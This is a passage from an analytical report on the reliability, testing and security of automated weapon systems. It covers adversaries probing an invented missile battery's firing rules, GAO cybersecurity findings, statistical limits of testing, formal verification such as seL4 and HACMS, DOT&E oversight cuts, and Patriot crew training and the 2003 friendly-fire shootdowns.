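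An opponent can find the speed threshold in a battery's firing rule without stealing the program. If he knows that it lies between 100 and 420 m/s, he can send an aircraft at 260 m/s and see whether the battery fires. Each approach halves the remaining range, so five approaches narrow it to 10 m/s. In practice he would need more, because he must also meet the rule's other conditions and the crew may sometimes intervene. But he can use unmanned aircraft, and he needs less evidence if the battery behaves consistently.

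An opponent may also want the battery to fire. Suppose it holds 16 missiles and fires two at each target. It will fire all 16 at eight cheap drones that fly fast enough, descend and give no friendly reply. The drones meet the rule's conditions, so the battery does what its designers intended, but it has no missiles left for the aircraft that follow.

There is little public evidence of enemies exploiting a system's rules in war, because armed forces rarely publish their engagement rules or admit that an enemy has worked them out. Scharre takes his main example from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. The official investigation attributed the crash to an automated program that took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally take several hours, and to the way high-speed trading programs reacted.

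In 2015, the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the market. An official at the futures regulator said that Sarao was at least significantly responsible for an imbalance of orders that helped to cause the 2010 flash crash. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders that he planned to cancel. He gave other traders' programs orders to react to, without breaking into anyone's computer. How much he contributed to the crash is still uncertain, because independent researchers found several causes. Because his orders were deceptive, the case lies somewhere between feeding a system false inputs and exploiting a known rule.

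Scharre also argues that nobody can test in advance how competing automated systems will react to each other, because rivals don't share their programs. Stock exchanges automatically pause trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. No similar authority can pause the fighting between two opposing armed forces.

### Chance and deliberate search

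Suppose that one natural input in a million triggers a hidden fault in the battery. The chance of meeting the fault at least once in 10,000 ordinary engagements is:

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1 per cent

A commander might well accept a one-in-a-million chance that a system will fail in an engagement. But that figure holds only if inputs keep arriving in their usual proportions. An opponent who finds the fault can produce the input that triggers it every time, which makes failure almost certain.

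How easily an opponent can find a fault triggered by about one input in a million depends on his access to the system. With a captured battery or an accurate simulation, he could try 1,000 random inputs a second and find it in about 17 minutes on average. If he could only watch real engagements, he would have to wait for about a million of them. An exact copy of the software would therefore help him greatly, even if its faults were very rare.

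The two kinds of risk fit into one formula. Let N be the number of engagements, p the natural chance of failure in each, q the chance that the opponent has found the fault, and a the share of engagements in which he can trigger it. Then:

expected failures = N × [(1 − q) × p + q × a]

If a fault causes a failure by chance once in a million engagements, the expected number of failures in 10,000 engagements with no opponent is 0.01. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an opponent has found the fault, and he could then trigger it in a tenth of the engagements, the expected number is about 50. The real number would be lower, because the crew would presumably stop using the battery long before the fiftieth failure, but the chance failure rate still matters little once an opponent is searching for the fault. Tests can estimate that rate, but the likelihood that he finds the fault and the share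 of engagements in which he can trigger it depend on his skill, access and patience.

An opponent who can't create the conditions that trigger a fault may still be able to exploit it by waiting for them. An Iraqi commander couldn't have made the Patriot's clock run faster, but if he had known about the clock error, he could have waited until a crew had kept its Patriot battery running for several days. Engineers who find a fault therefore need to ask whether an enemy could create or wait for the condition that triggers it, as well as how often that condition occurs naturally.

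### Intrusion into software, data and suppliers

Intruders can change the rules a system follows or the data it applies them to. They might get in through a maintenance laptop, a network connection or a supplier. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) points out that intruders may still reach weapons that have no internet connection through other routes, including removable media and radio and radar receivers. Many weapons also use commercial or open-source software and inherit its flaws. The buyer may not know which control equipment a supplier has built into the system.

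An attacker can reach a vital component through a less important one. In 2015, researchers remotely took control of a Jeep's brakes and engine. They entered through an internet-connected part and from there reached the car's internal network.

Security software often follows fixed rules too. A firewall, for instance, blocks or allows messages according to a list of conditions. As GAO notes, nobody can write a rule for every situation, so attackers look for situations the list doesn't cover. If a firewall blocks all messages from one country, attackers can make their messages appear to come from another.

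#### What GAO found in 2018

GAO found that nearly all the major American weapon programmes that underwent operational testing from 2012 to 2017 had weaknesses that could stop the weapon from doing its job. It reviewed security test reports on selected weapons from those years and interviewed test organisations, the National Security Agency and officials from nine major programmes. GAO chose the nine to cover different services and kinds of weapon, but they aren't statistically representative of the whole Pentagon.

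One team of two testers needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what was on their screens. A third made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The testers generally used fairly simple tools, and common problems included weak passwords and unencrypted communications. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

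Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undiscovered even though it was deliberately making "noise". When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators didn't suspect anything because unexplained crashes were normal. Operators of another system had stopped paying attention to its warning display because it was always red. Unreliable software can therefore hide an attack as well as cause accidents. This makes the incomplete records of F-35 computer resets more worrying, although nothing suggests that an enemy caused any of them.

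Known weaknesses weren't always fixed. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

Some programme officials dismissed the tests as unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy has more time and money. Most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years on a system. The officials' objection is partly valid for results such as "one hour to get in", because the extra information and access may have saved testers a lot of time. But it doesn't explain why programmes had left known weaknesses uncorrected,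 or why operators didn't notice a noisy attack.

GAO kept secret the weapons' names and how many it had reviewed, so readers can't calculate what share of systems had each problem. Programmes may also have repaired some weaknesses before the weapons entered service. But other limits would make the weapons look more secure than they were, because testers usually imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and sometimes couldn't test contractors' networks or had to simulate outside connections.

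#### What has changed since

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing more security testing during development. But three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in the contract at the start, and contractors only have to deliver what the contract specifies. The Army issued guidance on such requirements in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said that their guidance, which will also cover the Marine Corps, should be ready by the end of fiscal year 2028, a decade after the original review.

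In July 2026, GAO reported that fewer major programmes had completed security assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster track for prototypes and early production, four of 19 (21 per cent) had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to another track, compared with three of 12 (25 per cent) the year before. If one more programme had done so, the share would not have fallen, so these figures are stronger evidence of a lack of progress than of a decline.

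The programme for the B-52 bomber's new radar plans to carry out two key security tests after production starts, when GAO expects weaknesses to be harder to correct. GAO also reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law didn't require.

These follow-ups mostly count contracts, guidance and assessment dates. They don't repeat the break-in tests on a comparable group of weapons, so they can't show whether American weapons are harder to break into than they were in 2018.

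### Predictable to friend and enemy

Suppose the invented battery's commander wants to protect friendly pilots whose IFF equipment has failed. He tells them to approach at less than 300 m/s so that the battery will not fire on them. The instruction is easy to learn and test, and it works because the battery behaves predictably. For the same reason, an enemy pilot who learns it can approach in the same way.

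A rule could use more evidence, such as the aircraft's route or the radar it carries, so flying slowly would no longer be enough. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that this would create another danger. He starts from the "frame problem", the difficulty of making a program identify which facts matter without checking every one. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot pulls a wagon out of a room to save the battery on it, without considering that a bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot tries to work out every consequence of moving the wagon, and the bomb explodes while the robot is still calculating.

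Klincewicz expects any solution good enough for war to need enormously complex software, which would contain more errors and therefore more openings for hackers. He concludes that the Pentagon's demand for weapons robust enough to avoid unintended engagements conflicts with its demand that they be secure against tampering. His argument is strongest for the machines he has in mind, which would make ethical judgements among civilians. Adding two conditions to the battery's rule would require far less software, but a condition that depends on flight plans from another computer would still give an intruder one more way in.

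#### Random behaviour

If the battery chose its speed threshold at random each night between 250 and 350 m/s, an enemy approaching at 280 m/s would face a 30 per cent chance that the threshold was below his speed. A friendly pilot with broken IFF equipment would face the same chance at that speed, so the randomness could not make the enemy less safe without also making the friendly pilot less safe.

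Randomness works better where the crew doesn't need to know the exact choice. Suppose a radar can watch only one of two valleys at a time. If it switches between them on a fixed schedule, an enemy who knows the schedule can always use the other valley. If it chooses at random with equal chances, the enemy gets through unseen only half the time. The crew still knows that the radar will watch one of the two valleys and that the battery won't fire outside its assigned sector.

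A random threshold also makes testing harder. Testers who wanted to run 1,000 cases at every whole-number setting from 250 to 350 would need 101,000 runs. They could avoid many of these by reasoning about the rule, but they would still have to check the random choice. Investigators would need a record of each choice to reproduce an accident. Crews would also find it harder to spot a fault, because they would expect the system's behavior to vary from night to night.

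#### Secrecy

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't change how the battery behaves, so it requires no extra tests. But the crew, neighbouring units and every friendly pilot in the area need to be able to predict what the battery will do. Telling them all makes a leak likely, while an accident becomes more likely if some of them aren't told. The enemy can also gradually work out the threshold by watching when the battery fires.

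In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. IFF equipment follows a similar principle, since forces can change its codes without redesigning it. A stolen code soon becomes less useful, but a friendly pilot who carries last week's code looks like an enemy to the battery. Rules about speed or height are harder to protect because anyone can watch how an aircraft flies.

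Secrecy about weaknesses can also make them harder to fix. In 2018, GAO found that the Pentagon had trouble sharing information about vulnerabilities within and between weapon programmes. If one programme finds a flaw in a component and can't tell the others, they may leave the same flaw in place.

#### Frequent updates

Developers can also change the rules before an enemy learns them. Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. But officials from one programme told GAO they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, while testing a patch fully could take months. Some weapons also have to return to a particular place to receive new software.

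If the enemy needs two weeks to find a countermeasure, and developers then need 12 weeks to write, test and install a new version, the weapon stays ahead of countermeasures for only two weeks in every 14, about 14 per cent of the time. Cutting the developers' 12 weeks to two would raise this to 50 per cent. The two-week figure is Patt's estimate, and the slower fall in the monthly Excalibur data suggests that some weapons stay ahead for longer. But the calculation explains why developers come under pressure to shorten testing.

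Shorter testing increases the risk that an update breaks something that worked, as happened with the F-35. Crews also have to unlearn the old version, and neighbouring batteries may run different versions for weeks. Updating the battery's list of known enemy radars would probably cause little confusion. But if an update lowered the speed threshold from 300 to 270 m/s, a friendly pilot who hadn't heard about it could follow last month's instructions, approach at 280 m/s and risk being fired on by his own side.

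## What testing and formal proof can and cannot show

Armed forces mostly use testing to find a system's faults before an accident or an enemy exposes them. For some small programs, they can also prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Test results apply to the conditions the testers tried, and a proof applies only where its assumptions hold.

### From the laboratory to the field

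A new weapon usually goes through laboratory tests, simulation, live trials and operational tests, though these stages often overlap. In the laboratory, engineers can feed recorded radar echoes and artificial IFF replies to the invented battery's software, then compare its output with the right answer. They can check the speed rule at 299, 300 and 301 m/s and repeat the check after every change to the software. But a test of one program leaves out the programs it will work with. The tracking and IFF programs in the earlier example each passed their own tests, and the fault appeared only when a friendly jet flew behind a hill.

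Simulation lets engineers run thousands of raids, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage, but it leaves out whatever they didn't know or chose to simplify. They may also build the same mistake into both the system and the simulator. If they believe that friendly aircraft always reply within two seconds, they will program the battery to wait two seconds and write a simulator in which every reply arrives in time.

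A live trial uses a real radar, a real missile and a target drone, so the result no longer depends on a model of how they behave. But each shot uses up a missile and often a drone, so there may be only a few dozen shots. Safety officers keep other aircraft away from the range, so these trials never test the battery in crowded airspace. They also don't include firing at a piloted friendly jet to find out what happens when its IFF equipment fails.

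Operational tests add ordinary crews and often a mock enemy. US policy has required realistic tests of this kind for autonomous weapons since 2012 (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). They can reveal, for example, that a crew ignores a warning light because it is always on. But the mock enemy is played by colleagues, who stop looking for weaknesses when the test ends. A fault like the Patriot's, which made the battery lose its targets after about 20 hours of running, will appear only if testers leave the equipment on that long.

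#### When a simulator counts as evidence

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with live results. Suppose it correctly predicts where 30 missiles will go, each fired at a single drone in clear weather. This is good evidence that it can predict similar shots, but much weaker evidence that it can predict a raid by 12 aircraft under jamming, which is probably the kind of case the engineers wanted it for.

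The F-35's operational testers needed a simulator because outdoor ranges couldn't reproduce enough modern air defences. They finished the simulated trials in September 2023, years later than planned.

More simulated runs can't make up for conditions the simulator leaves out. Suppose a simulator covers 98 per cent of the situations the battery will meet in war, and the battery passes a million simulated engagements. Its failure rate in those situations is probably tiny. But the runs don't test the other 2 per cent, so the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, however many more runs the battery passes.

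Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers allow very long simulated tests, so the number of tests matters less than it once did. The main doubts are then about the test harness, which feeds the system its inputs, and the test oracle, which checks whether each output was right. An oracle for the battery must correctly identify which simulated aircraft the battery should have fired at. If engineers write the oracle from the same faulty specification as the battery, it will mark the battery's resulting errors as correct.

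### What a run of clean tests allows

A system that passes every test may still have a substantial chance of failing. Let p be its probability of failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is:

P(no failures in n tests) = (1 − p)^n

At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

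The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, n tests in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Tests in a row without failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Firing 20 missiles without a failure shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the weapon fails at most about 14 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at most 0.1 per cent of the time would take 2,995 firings without a failure. Few programmes could afford that many, although a laboratory could run as many tests on a missile battery's software in an afternoon.

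The formula requires independent tests. Twenty firings on one calm morning, with missiles from one production batch, share many conditions, so they may all succeed for the same reason. Repeating a test of deterministic software with exactly the same state and inputs adds no evidence, because the output can't change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a statistical method for making cautious claims when assessors aren't sure that their tests were independent.

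An even more important assumption is that the tests resemble use. If they don't, a failure rate that is correct for the test range can be badly wrong for war. Suppose the battery never fails in a quiet sky but fails in one engagement in ten when the sky is crowded. If the sky is crowded in 1 per cent of tests, the failure rate in testing is 0.1 per cent. If it is crowded in 30 per cent of wartime engagements, the rate in war is 3 per cent, 30 times as high. An opponent who searches for faults can widen the difference by creating the conditions in which the battery fails.

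Testers should therefore look for difficult cases, but the bound applies only when cases are drawn in the same proportions as in use. A programme needs both kinds of test and has to keep their results separate. A perfect test record may mean only that the testing was not thorough. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, adds that if developers are punished for every fault, they will report fewer faults without making fewer.

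### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation often requires a critical system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

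No test programme can show such a low rate. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

t ≈ 3/λ = 3 × 10^9 hours

A single unit would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure. Ten thousand units running day and night would need 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten units.

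One way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a slow system. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so there is little waiting time between inputs to cut.

The other way to estimate reliability is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

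Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which the estimated average time between failures rose from about 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly 12 times as much total testing. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that cause failures less often and are harder to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

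They also calculated what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after t0 hours without failure:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10 per cent. The observer could be more optimistic if he had strong prior reasons to trust the program, such as its developers' good record with the way they work. But such evidence gives only limited confidence. If all eight systems built with a method have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90 per cent chance of success.

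These arguments concern what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service. A program may still be that reliable, and some have turned out to be. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini also said they had not set a fixed limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

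Military requirements are often less strict than civil ones, because a force may accept some risk of malfunction in return for protection from the enemy. Suppose an army wants to show that its batteries cause at most one unintended engagement per 100,000 hours. It needs about 300,000 hours without one, which 60 batteries could accumulate in seven months. But those hours would come from peacetime, with no enemy aircraft in the sky and nobody jamming the radar. And if the true rate were exactly one in 100,000 hours, the 60 batteries would have about five unintended engagements a year.

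An army can also start with a few batteries in simple conditions and expand their use as they accumulate hours of safe operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a policy for self-driving vehicles, in which each stage depends on a cautious prediction from the evidence so far. In a war, though, the army may need all 60 batteries on the first night.

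### Testing combinations of settings

A system with 30 two-way switches has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible configurations. Testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. The number of possible memory states is far larger.

But many failures need only one or two particular settings. With 30 switches there are 435 pairs, and each pair has four combinations (off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on). Eight tests can cover all 1,740 combinations. In the first test, every switch is off. Each switch is on in exactly four of the other seven tests, and no two switches are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for 30 switches.

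For any two of these switches, the first test covers the case where both are off. Each switch is on in a different group of four of the other seven tests. Any two such groups must overlap, so both switches are on together at least once. Because the groups differ but are the same size, each switch is also on at least once while the other is off. As *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) explains, mathematicians know the smallest number of tests that covers all pairs of two-way switches, and for 30 switches that number is eight. The general problem, which includes switches with more than two settings and combinations of more than two switches, remains unsolved.

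#### How many factors a failure needs

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many factors must combine to make real software fail. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) collects the results. The table shows the share of failures that needed no more than the given number of factors.

| Software | One factor | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer | Most factors needed |
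|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while the errors in the other programs arose naturally. Testing every pair would have caught 97 per cent of the medical failures but only 62 per cent of the network failures. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more, and call it insufficient for mission-critical software.

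Testing larger groups of inputs takes more tests, but far fewer than testing every combination. Thirteen tests cover every combination of settings for any three of ten switches, which have 1,024 possible configurations. For a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, and therefore 10^20 possible combinations, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimated that about 20,000 tests might cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

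In its online guidance, NIST reports that it has never seen a failure involving more than six factors. Testing all groups of six would be as good as testing everything if that held for every program, but NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that the method can't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence is also incomplete, because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the factors, and a failure involving eight factors may be so rare that nobody has reported it.

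Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that the method may work less well for real-time software, where the order and timing of events matter. This is a problem for weapons, because a list of switch positions can't describe a friendly reply that arrives 1.999 seconds after the query while the processor is busy. Testers can add timing as a factor, but they then have to choose a few values to represent a continuous range.

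Testing combinations of conditions can reveal a fault only if the tests include the condition that triggers it. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its software could not handle the rocket's horizontal speed, which was higher than the older Ariane 4's. Speed is a single factor, and one test at the right speed would have triggered the fault. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed the Patriot's clock error only if the settings had included hours since start-up, with 100 as one of the values. At Eielson, testing every combination of four conditions would have helped only if testers had included water in the hydraulic fluid.

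### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, under stated assumptions. Unlike a test, it can cover every input and state at once. For example, engineers might prove that a missile battery never launches at a track labelled "friendly", without testing each aircraft.

The best-known example of formally proven software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the innermost program, which controls the memory and processor time that other programs get. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, announced a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. Among other things, the proof ruled out crashes and the memory errors that hackers often exploit. A computer program checked each step of the proof.

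Testing and trial use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the work on the proof found another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification. This is strong evidence that proof can find errors that ordinary testing misses.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written machine-level code worked correctly. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program on one type of processor, so they no longer had to trust the compiler there, but they still had to trust the hardware.

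The seL4 proof took about 11 person-years, plus another nine for tools and methods that the team could use again. At the same effort per line, a proof for a program of the F-35's size would take about 25,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because large programs have more interactions to reason about.

#### The HACMS trials

Designers can get much of the benefit of formal proof by proving correct a small part of the software that protects the rest. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

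The engineers used seL4 to divide the helicopter's mission computer into compartments, and wrote some other parts in programming languages that rule out common errors. They left ordinary, unproved software in less important compartments. DARPA then gave a team of professional hackers control of the compartment that ran the camera, and six weeks to attack from it. The hackers could disrupt the camera software but couldn't reach the flight controls. A later trial repeated the attack in flight, with the same result.

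Before the changes, the hackers had been able to take over the helicopter, so their later failure shows a real improvement. The failed attacks are still only a test, and a different team with more time might have found a way in through the hardware or another part the proof did not cover. But the hackers' failure is what we would expect from the proof, which makes it more convincing than six weeks without a successful attack would be for a system with no proof.

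#### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof checks a program against its specification, so it can't show that the specification is right. If the specification tells the battery to wait two seconds for a friendly reply, a program that does so would pass, even if many replies take three seconds.

Whether a formal proof exposes a fault depends on how people write the specification. For the Patriot, a specification that required the computer's elapsed time to match real time within a tiny error would have made the proof fail and led engineers to the fault. One that described the calculation using the same shortened numbers as the computer might have allowed the proof to succeed despite the fault.

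A proof also cannot show that a sensor's readings are correct. If an enemy sends the helicopter false GPS signals, the proved kernel will still keep the camera away from the flight controls, but the flight controls, working as designed, will steer towards the wrong place. Similarly, a proof that the battery never fires on a track labelled "friendly" doesn't protect a friendly pilot whose broken identification equipment never replied.

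Littlewood and Strigini raised both kinds of objection in their 1993 article. They wrote that better tools could greatly reduce errors in proofs, but that the mismatch between a formal description and the real world would remain. They thought proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such case at the time. The seL4 kernel is probably the clearest case since then. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so even a careful buyer had little basis for quantifying the remaining risk.

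### Why updates reopen old results

Evidence from tests or proofs applies only to the version that engineers examined. If the battery passes 2,995 tests and a programmer then changes one line, the new version strictly has no test record. The change may be harmless, but someone has to show that it is. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, because one new fault can cause far more failures than the old one did.

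Repeating every test and analysis after each change would be impractical, so engineers try to work out which results a change affects. Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposes recording which versions of which inputs each piece of evidence depended on. A computer can then pick out the results that relied on an older version. For instance, if an analysis of the whole battery used the old radar's reliability figure, installing a new radar would make that analysis out of date.

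*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies a similar idea but varies the response. Depending on the size of the change and what the evidence relied on, engineers may record the change, ask a person to confirm that the old result still holds, or run the test again. The records also list the test conditions and a review date, since evidence can become outdated even when the software stays the same. For example, the arrival of an allied squadron with different IFF codes could make the battery's old results misleading.

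Such records work only if engineers know which parts of the system depend on each other. In Skeel's account of the Patriot, the new time conversion was correct but gave wrong results when combined with unchanged old code. A list of dependencies that omitted this connection would have marked the old code as safe. A proof that the kernel keeps programs separate can rule out some dependencies. If the kernel stops a map display from changing the firing program's memory, a new map can't corrupt the firing rule. The new map might still slow a shared network and delay a friendly reply, so testers would have to check the timing.

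A record of safe operation can still be useful evidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studied how far a self-driving vehicle's safe operation in one setting supports claims about its safety in another, if there is good reason to think that the new setting is no worse. The earlier record raised confidence, but each additional hour helped less, and the total gain was limited. The study left changes to the software itself for future work. A long clean record is therefore a reason for optimism about a battery with updated software, but the battery still needs new tests.

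### The Pentagon's test office

This work requires people who know what a test left out. The US Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to oversee operational testing independently of the offices that develop weapons. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its staff, with the stated aim of removing work that the law didn't require or that others already did, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the cuts eliminated nearly 100 civilian posts.

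A Senate committee report called for a review, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

The cuts came as the Pentagon was trying to field weapons faster. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E had received $10.6 million specifically to widen its oversight of fast-track programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's findings are good evidence that oversight has become thinner, but they don't show that more faulty weapons have reached the troops. Such an increase would be hard to measure if testers are documenting fewer faults.

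DOT&E can report problems, but its findings don't automatically stop a programme. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 on 12 March 2024, a month after a DOT&E report described serious shortcomings (Defense Daily, *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead*). The reports have also become harder to find. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found that DOT&E had removed links to 25 years of annual reports. POGO has since put copies online.

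DOT&E still publishes new results. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains the F-35 findings on unstable software and missing combat functions, and also covers the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb for destroying underground targets. US aircraft dropped 14 of these bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. DOT&E reported that the bombs guided accurately and worked as intended, and then removed the weapon from its oversight list.

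These drops were made in combat, so their realism is not in doubt. But if the drops are treated as independent, 14 successes alone are compatible with a failure probability of up to 19 per cent. The bomb's earlier tests presumably lower that figure. The drops also came from a single operation, and they provide little evidence of how the bomb would perform against an enemy who could jam its guidance.

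## What crews are trained to expect and what the system does

Few operators read a weapon's code. They learn from instructors, manuals, drills and ordinary shifts what each symbol means, what each button does, and how often the system is right. In combat they act on that understanding. If it leaves out something the system can do, a crew can follow its training exactly and still be surprised.

### What drills leave out

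Suppose a school trains crews for the invented battery with 200 simulated attacks. Every track is hostile, the radar data are clean, and the battery is always in the same mode. A trainee who presses "engage" whenever the prompt appears scores 100 per cent, the same as one who checks each track. If the school also grades speed, the trainee who never checks gets the better mark.

Ordinary duty may not fill this gap, because serious faults are rare. If a false track appears once in 5,000 hours on average, and an operator serves 500 hours before moving to another job, the chance that she ever sees one is:

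1 − e^(−500/5,000) ≈ 0.095

More than nine in ten operators would therefore never see a false track in peacetime. Wrong modes are also hard to practise, because the instructor usually sets the mode in a drill and everyone knows what it is. In the field, an earlier shift may have changed it.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army cut training and put less experienced people in Patriot crews. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that training before the 2003 invasion of Iraq concentrated on getting crews certified for duty. An Army board later criticised this training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley called the result "brittle", a word engineers use for software that copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations.

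Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account was partly a defense of his own warning. But British and American inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns also found that crews had learned to trust the system.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where more objects can be confused with missiles. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

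Ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to control each step, so crews used automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army trusted that mode too much afterward.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how the Patriot missile system performed in Iraq in 2003. The Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

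Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. But the same two mistakes look very different as a share of the Patriot's engagements:

share of sorties: 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

share of engagements: 2 / 11 ≈ 18%

Hawley (2008) used the 18 per cent figure in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*. A crew that has watched hundreds of friendly aircraft cross its screen has good reason to think the system rarely mistakes one for a missile. But when a missile symbol appears, the crew needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate could produce nearly as many false missile symbols as there were real missiles.

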